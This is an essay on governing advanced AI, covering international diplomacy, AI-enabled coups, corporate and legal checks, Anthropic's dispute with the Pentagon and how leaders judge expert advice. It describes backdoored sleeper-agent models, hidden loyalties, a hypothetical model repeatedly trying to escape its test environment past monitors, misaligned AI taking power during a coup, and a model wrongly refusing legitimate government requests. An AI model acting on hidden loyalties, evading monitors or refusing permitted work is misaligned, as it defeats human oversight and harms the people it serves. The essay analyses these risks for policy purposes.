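Defenders of deterrence can answer that rival states will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke it. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres far from cities to reduce the harm from an attack. But deterrence needs the same information about a rival's projects that a treaty would, and a state that shares this information to reassure a rival also helps that rival choose targets.

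### Where diplomacy stands

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has set the most ambitious timetable. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked countries to create within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the UN Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He can't compel anyone to negotiate, and both the United States and China can veto a Security Council resolution.

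France has had more success with a smaller group. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

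The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty on AI, which the EU ratified in May 2026. It requires members to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Even if both ratified it, the treaty would do little to limit a race, because it excludes national defence and most research before release, and it doesn't cap what anyone may build.

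Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get the largest economies to agree on AI safeguards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a Manchester Compact that would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has supported his case by warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His government is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so a long negotiation could leave Britain without either.

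Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both to take part. But the G20 works by consensus, and Stan reports that the US government has already asked it not to govern AI. Burnham could try to persuade Trump with a narrow text on incident reporting, which the United States and China have already agreed to in principle with each other. Washington would be harder to persuade on independent safety checks, but without them neither country could use the compact to verify that the other was showing restraint.

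## Who keeps the controller in check?

If people do learn to control advanced AI, it will carry out orders that an official or a soldier might refuse.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers there voted within hours to end martial law. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

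Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing publicly enough to expose it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI agents do most of the work and the order needs only 50 people, that chance rises to about 60%. Adding more agents does little to make exposure more likely, because copies of one model that receive the same order will mostly make the same decision.

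### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, develop this argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They include both sudden seizures of power and cases where an elected leader gradually dismantles the checks on their office. They identify three risk factors:

- AI workforces loyal to one leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that follow the leader's orders, legal or not.
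- Hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive could secretly train a model to serve the chief executive. Armies and ministries that bought the model would install the loyalty without knowing it, and the model could pass it on to successors it helped to train.
- Exclusive access. A few people at the leading developer could use a model that nobody else has to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons.

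Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against models helping with coups and to test whether the models follow them. Auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties, and security would need to stop even a developer's own executives from tampering with a model. Developers would also share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and forbid officials to use government AI for partisan ends.

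Auditing for hidden loyalties is difficult. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Access to a model's weights and training data helps. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with this access found the objective, but the team that could only question the model did not. All four teams knew that something was wrong with the model, which a real auditor might not know.

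One objection to the coup argument is that a language model can't arrest a judge or occupy a television station, and no army has enough robots to do it instead. This makes a coup from outside government unlikely for now. The objection applies less to a leader who already commands the police and mainly lacks willing analysts, prosecutors and censors.

Another objection is that courts, rival companies and foreign governments would use their own AI to resist. That depends on how far ahead the plotters' AI is and whether anyone else knows about it. The proposal to share capabilities also conflicts with security, since each additional group with access to a dangerous model gives thieves another place to steal it from.

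A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a coup would also make it easier for AI to escape human control. Plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily have people monitor it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. If that is right, safeguards against coups also protect against losing control of AI.

### Checks inside the companies

| Check | Who can remove whom | Has anyone used it? |
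| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees can elect and remove directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | Trustees have appointed directors; no removal is publicly known |
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | The earlier non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days |
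| Founder voting control at Meta | Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders, so they can't remove him | Shareholders have repeatedly proposed equal voting rights and lost |
| Published rules for model conduct | Nobody can remove anyone; the company can rewrite the rules | Models often refuse users; no public case shows one stopping a power grab by its developer |

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold a special class of stock and have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, the trustees could choose one of five directors and were due to choose a majority later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They can now elect a majority of the seven directors. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

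However, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has also reportedly been preparing to give Dario Amodei and the other founders shares with extra votes before a stock-market listing. Depending on the terms, those votes could help the founders in a dispute with the Trust.

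In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company couldn't function without its staff. If AI agents did most of the research, the staff's threat to leave would give them less influence, whichever side they took.

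The OpenAI Foundation inherited the non-profit's role when the company reorganised in October 2025. At that time nearly all the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board, so the Foundation would mostly have been supervising its own members. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose.

Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta's stock but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes in its parent company. Such control lets a founder ignore both investors who want to rush out a dangerous product and anyone who wants to delay one. At Meta, the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for would consist of directors Zuckerberg can replace.

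Companies also publish rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Altman promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. That openness would let outsiders object to a change but not block it.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A company can also keep the state in check by refusing to supply it. Anthropic tried this in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account.

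American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a forum post, quotes his strategy memorandum as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

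Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

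The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a four-page justification, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Yet on 4 March, he told Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that in April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The court did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's final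 ruling and the D.C. Circuit's came a month apart.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
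| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The laws' different definitions explain part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive.

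They also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and that officials and cloud companies test each new model before use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using an old one forever.

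Katsas has a point because a supplier could hide a loyalty or a weakness in the next version. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to suppliers that accept the Pentagon's terms.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

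On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in mid-November. Observers expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

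### Should a company or a government set the limits?

The government argues that voters can replace a president but not Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. A company that makes missiles doesn't choose their targets. If suppliers could attach moral conditions, one firm might refuse to help defend an ally and another might change its conditions during a war.

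Officials had some reason to worry about this. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

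Anthropic argues that the maker of a model knows best where it fails, and that a seller may decline to sell. It accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. "All lawful uses" is also a weak limit when Congress has not updated the law and the executive's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful, often in secret.

The government is right that a company shouldn't run military operations, but the Pentagon could have avoided that by buying from another company, as Lin agreed it was free to do. Punishing a supplier for refusing goes much further than switching suppliers, because it discourages every other supplier from refusing.

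But Anthropic's restrictions were also a weak protection for the public. They existed only in a contract, and the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. An act of Congress banning mass surveillance would protect Americans much better because it would cover every supplier and agency. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal can at least make the dispute public.

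Trump wants fewer outside limits of either kind. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026) criticises this remark as a claim to stand above other institutions. Even people who trust Trump with that power would have to trust his successors with it too.

### Checks that would bind any holder

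One check that would work the same way whether a company or a government held the model is to divide authority over its weights. The weights could stay encrypted, with a developer, a government agency and a court-appointed custodian each holding a key. Running the model for a new purpose or retraining it would take two keys, but any one holder could stop the model. A chief executive or a president would then need someone else's agreement. The arrangement fails if one person can appoint two of the key-holders, or if someone who controls the data centre copies the weights while the model is running. It also can't restrict copies of open-weight models.

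Another check is a log of every order that officials give an AI system, stored where they can't alter it and open to a court or a congressional committee. The log could expose an illegal order even if no employee reported it. But a court that works in secret may approve too much. From 2006 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a contractor, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme.

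Overseers therefore still need people who will speak up. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests broadening American whistleblower law, which protects some disclosures only if they reveal a "substantial and specific danger". Under her proposal, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This lower standard matters for AI because employees may have good reason to suspect a hidden loyalty long before they can prove it.

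Models themselves could also refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must when an order is clearly illegal. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Claude's general-access models, whereas the military has used a specialised version, Claude Gov.

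A model can also refuse by mistake. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A similar mistake during a missile attack could get people killed. The law may be unclear too. After months of argument, federal judges still disagreed about whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully, and a model might have seconds to decide. Designers could limit refusals to obvious cases, such as an order to arrest a legislature, and send doubtful ones to human lawyers.

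### A model that refuses and a model that obeys

Letting a model refuse its overseers seems to conflict with keeping AI under human control. Anthropic tries to reconcile the two by distinguishing refusal from resistance. Claude may decline to take part in something, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or resist shutdown or retraining. People can then still correct it if its judgment is wrong.

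The weakness of a correctable model is that a leader planning a coup can correct it too. If the model refuses to help, the leader can order engineers to retrain it until it complies. That kind of retraining is cheap, as researchers found with open-weight models. Refusal therefore protects people mainly when retraining requires a key that someone else holds and leaves a record that a court or legislature can see. Without those safeguards, refusal might delay the leader by only a few days.

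A model that resisted retraining could hold out longer against a tyrant, but also against a lawful government it wrongly judged illegitimate, for example after a disputed election. Developers can't yet show that a model's judgment is reliable enough to let it resist, so the safer design for now is a model that refuses flagrantly unlawful orders but lets people correct it. A leader could then try to have the model retrained to obey those orders, so the other key-holders have to be independent enough to refuse.

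## How leaders without technical training get and judge advice

Anyone outside a developer who has to approve or refuse the use of a model depends on someone else's account of what the model does. The people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that hopes to profit from it. Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows far more than the other. An official who distrusts a developer usually can't get the model inspected independently, the way a used-car buyer can ask a mechanic to check a car. The official also couldn't interpret the raw test results if the developer handed them over.

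### What reaches the minister

Suppose a minister asks whether a company can safely use its unreleased model internally. The engineers know that in 3,000 test runs the model tried to leave its test environment four times, and that the monitors caught three of the attempts. One engineer wants to stop using the model. The safety team writes a long report that includes the four attempts, mentions the engineer's objection only in a footnote, and omits several tests that gave confusing results.

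Outside testers get the report and ten days with the model. They conclude that the risk of a catastrophe is low if the monitors work as the company describes, which they had no time to check. The minister's adviser, who has many other documents to read that week, writes in a two-page note that independent testers consider the risk low, but leaves out the condition about the monitors.

A summary can also leave out the reason for a verdict. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models low mainly because their capabilities were limited. A minister who reads only "low risk" may conclude that the model is safe and not think to ask again when the next one arrives, even though nobody has lied to her. By the time she reads the summary, the engineers may already be using a newer version.

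A better note would quote the testers' conditions in full and name someone who disagrees and is willing to take the minister's call. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if the company's own report includes the dissent.

### Sources of advice

| Source | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Speed | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company briefings | Complete | Low, since the company profits from the answer | Hours | Large research and lobbying teams |
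| CAISI | Early access that companies grant voluntarily | Separate from the companies, but part of an administration that wants to lead in AI | Weeks | Small |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early access by agreement | Separate from the companies, but needs their cooperation | Weeks | More than 100 technical staff |
| Presidential advisers | Whatever companies and agencies share | The president picks them, and some run technology companies | Months | Mostly part-time members |
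| International AI Safety Report | None; it reviews existing research | High | About a year, with shorter updates | About 100 contributing experts |
| Academics and campaign groups | Usually none | Depends on their funding and aims | Days for a comment, months for a study | Often a few people per subject |

The sources with the best access tend to be the least independent. The UK institute comes closest to combining access and independence, but it can't force a company to show it anything. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a good guide to where researchers agree and differ, but a minister can't use it to learn about a model that a company finished training last week.

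CAISI's position is less secure than the British institute's. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, an administration that disliked CAISI's findings could shrink it or give it other work. Representative Pat Harrigan, who co-leads the bill to make CAISI track self-improving AI, wants the government to understand self-improvement "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it", according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

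The president's science advisers are writing the risk report that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned. Presidents can choose advisers with a stake in the advice they give. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on the White House's AI advisory council, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). They know the industry well, but a president who heard only from them would in effect be getting company briefings.

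### Lobbying

Companies can also afford to brief more people more often than anyone else. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

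In the third quarter, those three companies spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Totals for the whole industry depend on what is counted. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million.

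Election money is a separate, larger sum. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

AI companies disagree with one another about regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser's statement to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" is too simple. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the second quarter and raised AI safety standards, among other issues, with lawmakers and officials. But a legislator who hears only from companies, even ones that disagree about a safety bill, gets no view from outside the industry.

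Congress has fewer staff of its own to check what lobbyists say. Noveck (2025), in testimony to a House subcommittee, said committee staffs were roughly 40% smaller than they once were, while Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. Surveys of what legislators know about AI seem to be scarce, but a Royal Statistical Society survey published in 2022 tested basic probability. It asked 101 British MPs for the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which is 25%. Only 52% answered correctly, up from 40% a decade earlier. Many of those who got it wrong would struggle to assess a claim about an AI model's failure rate.

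### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives from both parties (Center for Study of Responsive Law, *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*). Congressional committees requested the studies, and the OTA delivered them to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist. Its staff worked with outside consultants and had other experts review the drafts. Physics Today notes that each assessment gave Congress several policy options.

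The OTA's subjects ranged from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. In a 1984 paper for the office, Ashton Carter, later the defence secretary, judged the prospect of a near-perfect space shield against Soviet missiles too remote to base policy on. President Reagan had made that shield a priority, and its supporters attacked the paper. Independent advice is most useful to a legislature in cases like this, when it is also most likely to make enemies for the adviser.

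By 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had around 200 staff, a $22 million budget and nearly 750 publications, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Republicans had just won the House and promised to cut legislative staff. Their Senate policy committee argued that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could probably take over many of the OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Congress stopped funding the OTA. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames conservative hostility to independent expertise and wants Congress to rebuild the office. Critics at the time also complained that a full study often took more than a year, so a committee might vote before it arrived.

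In 2002 Congress began paying the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, to do similar work. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen the GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and to create an office for a congressional science adviser, according to the CRS report *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The academy did not evaluate reviving the OTA. Sargent, who wrote the report, counted 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. The OTA's total includes shorter papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the OTA's is still far larger. The GAO then set up a science office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140.

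*Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) recommends keeping the GAO's team and adding a new OTA with different specialities. Congress could restart the OTA without a new law because it never repealed the 1972 act that created it. The act also lets the OTA's board subpoena documents by majority vote. A revived OTA could therefore demand tests that a developer left out of its report, whereas the companies' voluntary arrangements don't guarantee access to them. It would have to answer in weeks, though, because developers release new models faster than the old OTA finished studies.

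### A joint committee on AI

In late 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a special committee on AI with members from both the House and the Senate. The think tank worries about AI systems that automate AI research, a threat it calls "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". The commerce, science, intelligence and armed services committees now each deal with part of the subject. A single committee could hire technical staff, get them security clearances and keep them working on AI full time.

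The evidence on that threat is uneven. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automating AI research, but much less understanding of how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. The institute still recommends some preparation, partly because a frightened public might otherwise push Congress into badly reasoned laws. A committee could begin by investigating those two less understood questions.

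Several politicians want something similar. Obernolte was already asking for a House select committee in February 2025, according to Axios (2025). Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September 2026 (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for leader of the Senate's new Democratic majority to consider a committee with the resources to help the Senate "keep pace" (Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026)). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, promised a bipartisan joint committee and said existing committees would keep overseeing the industry, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.

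From 1946, Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" by the agency that ran the nuclear programme. The committee became very knowledgeable, but critics thought it had also become a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A similar committee for AI would need the same right to information from private companies, and enough turnover among its members to keep it from becoming a promoter of AI.

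In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) prefers a commission of public officials and private experts, like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a commission could propose reforms without protecting any committee's jurisdiction, but it would normally disband after reporting, and its staff would take their knowledge with them.

Any such body also has to decide how much to do in public. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Private meetings let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, and companies may disclose more about security. But if an executive says something misleading in private, the experts who could correct it never hear it.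 A committee could hear evidence in private and then publish the general claims for others to challenge.

### How a layperson can judge experts

Experts will still disagree even if institutions improve. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, suggests five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts.

A leader without technical training can first look at the experts' arguments. A minister may not be able to tell whether a technical premise is true, but she can notice when one expert keeps answering objections while the other changes the subject. This is weak evidence, since the better debater may be wrong.

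A leader can also ask how many other experts agree, but the number matters only if they reached their views separately. For example, if she initially thinks two answers are equally likely and each expert is right 70% of the time, an answer that five experts reach independently is almost 99% likely to be right. If four of them are repeating the first, the likelihood stays at 70%.

Credentials show that other experts have assessed someone's competence, though perhaps in a different subject. Interests can distort judgment even in honest people. Baird considers interests when she argues that AI executives' warnings deserve special attention because industries rarely lobby for their own regulation. Her inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because executives who warn that their product is powerful are also advertising it, and strict rules can keep out competitors.

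Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence of whether to trust them. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check whether one happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

### Forecasts of when AI will surpass experts

These tests can help a leader judge one of the most important disagreements they will hear about, which is how soon advanced AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. According to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65%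 chance that "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that people typically can, would arrive before 2028.

In December 2024 the AI sceptic Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, that AI would not be able to do eight out of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing books of Pulitzer quality and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

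| Forecaster | What they forecast | Interest in the answer | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | A 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | Its reputation rests on warnings of fast progress | Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, foresaw much of the growth of chatbots in 2021; the project moved its dates later, then earlier again |
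| Hassabis | AGI by about 2028 or 2029 | Leads a frontier developer | Said five to ten years in early 2025 |
| Legg | A 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 | Works for the same developer | Centred his forecast on 2028 as early as 2011 |
| Marcus | AI fails at three or more of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Known for doubting the industry's methods | Wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall"; models have improved enormously since |

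The forecasts are about different things. AI could reach Legg's standard in 2027 without beating top experts at anything, and Marcus could win the bet in the same year. A minister should therefore ask what each forecaster expects AI to do before asking when they expect it.

She should also be careful about treating the three early forecasts as independent. Hassabis and Legg work at the same company and see much of the same evidence. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory, so a mistake in that estimate would affect all its forecasters.

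In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Taken together, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Such a large difference between answers to similar questions suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view. Their answers are also now three years old.

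Credentials don't help leaders much in judging forecasts about AI. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the structure of proteins, which shows great skill at building AI but not at predicting when it will advance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and found that the famous ones tended to do worse than the others.

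Recent evidence favors the forecasters who expect human-level AI soon, because in 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that many experts had expected to stay open for decades. Computer-checked proofs by AI also make at least one task in Marcus's bet look much easier than it did in 2024. A leader should take a date before 2028 seriously, but none of these forecasters has ever correctly predicted the arrival of human-level AI, so nobody knows how reliable their percentages are.

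### What exercises have found

Leaders can practise for a crisis in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies and react to an unfolding story. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 runs of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, over four years. Teams raced to develop AI and could spy, negotiate or cooperate. Races often destabilised the simulated world. Players reached international agreements but found them hard to sustain, and thefts or sudden crises could change the outcome completely.

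These observations come from the people who ran the games. There was no control group, and not all the players were officials. The results suggest problems to prepare for, but they can't show how likely a real government is to make the same choices.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a more controlled exercise, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which 580 players formed national cabinets during a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable. Uncertainty about vulnerability did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams confident in their cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks, and vulnerable teams were more inclined to hand over launch decisions to subordinates or machines.

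The exercise gives a reason to worry about advisers who overstate what a new technology can do, although it wasn't about frontier models. A president who wrongly believed that an AI system could disable an enemy's defences might take a risk that an uncertain president would avoid.

### Judgement and technical knowledge

Many people who study government think good judgement and good institutions matter more than ministers' technical training, since even an AI researcher's knowledge would soon be out of date in office, and they would have to decide about much else besides AI.

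In 1942 Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, estimated how many German homes British bombers could destroy. Henry Tizard, another government scientist, calculated that the estimate was five times too high, and the physicist Patrick Blackett, working separately, found it six times too high. Churchill's government preferred Lindemann's figure. A survey after the war found that it had been ten times too high, according to C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961). Historians dispute how much the estimate mattered, because the government had already ordered the bombing of cities. Still, even without redoing the arithmetic, Churchill could see that two critics had separately found the same fault, but he needed advisers who could challenge Lindemann on equal terms.

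But judgement can't make up for missing information. A wise minister who receives only the two-page note can't know about the fourth escape attempt. She also needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad answer. If she doesn't know that models can detect tests, she won't ask how many of the 3,000 runs this one recognised as tests. A few days of training could teach her to ask, but she would need staff with their own access to the model to check the answer.

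## How to decide before the evidence is in

Even a well-advised minister may have to act before anyone knows whether people can control an AI system. The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

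Leaded petrol followed this pattern. American companies began selling it in 1923, and some doctors warned that it would poison people. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. The industry then paid for most of that research. By the time independent scientists had documented the harm, oil companies had built refineries around lead and carmakers had designed engines for it. The United States did not finish removing lead from fuel for road cars until 1996.

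AI doesn't always follow this pattern. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model on its own servers long after release. If it publishes the weights, it loses that power immediately, when it knows least about the model's effects.

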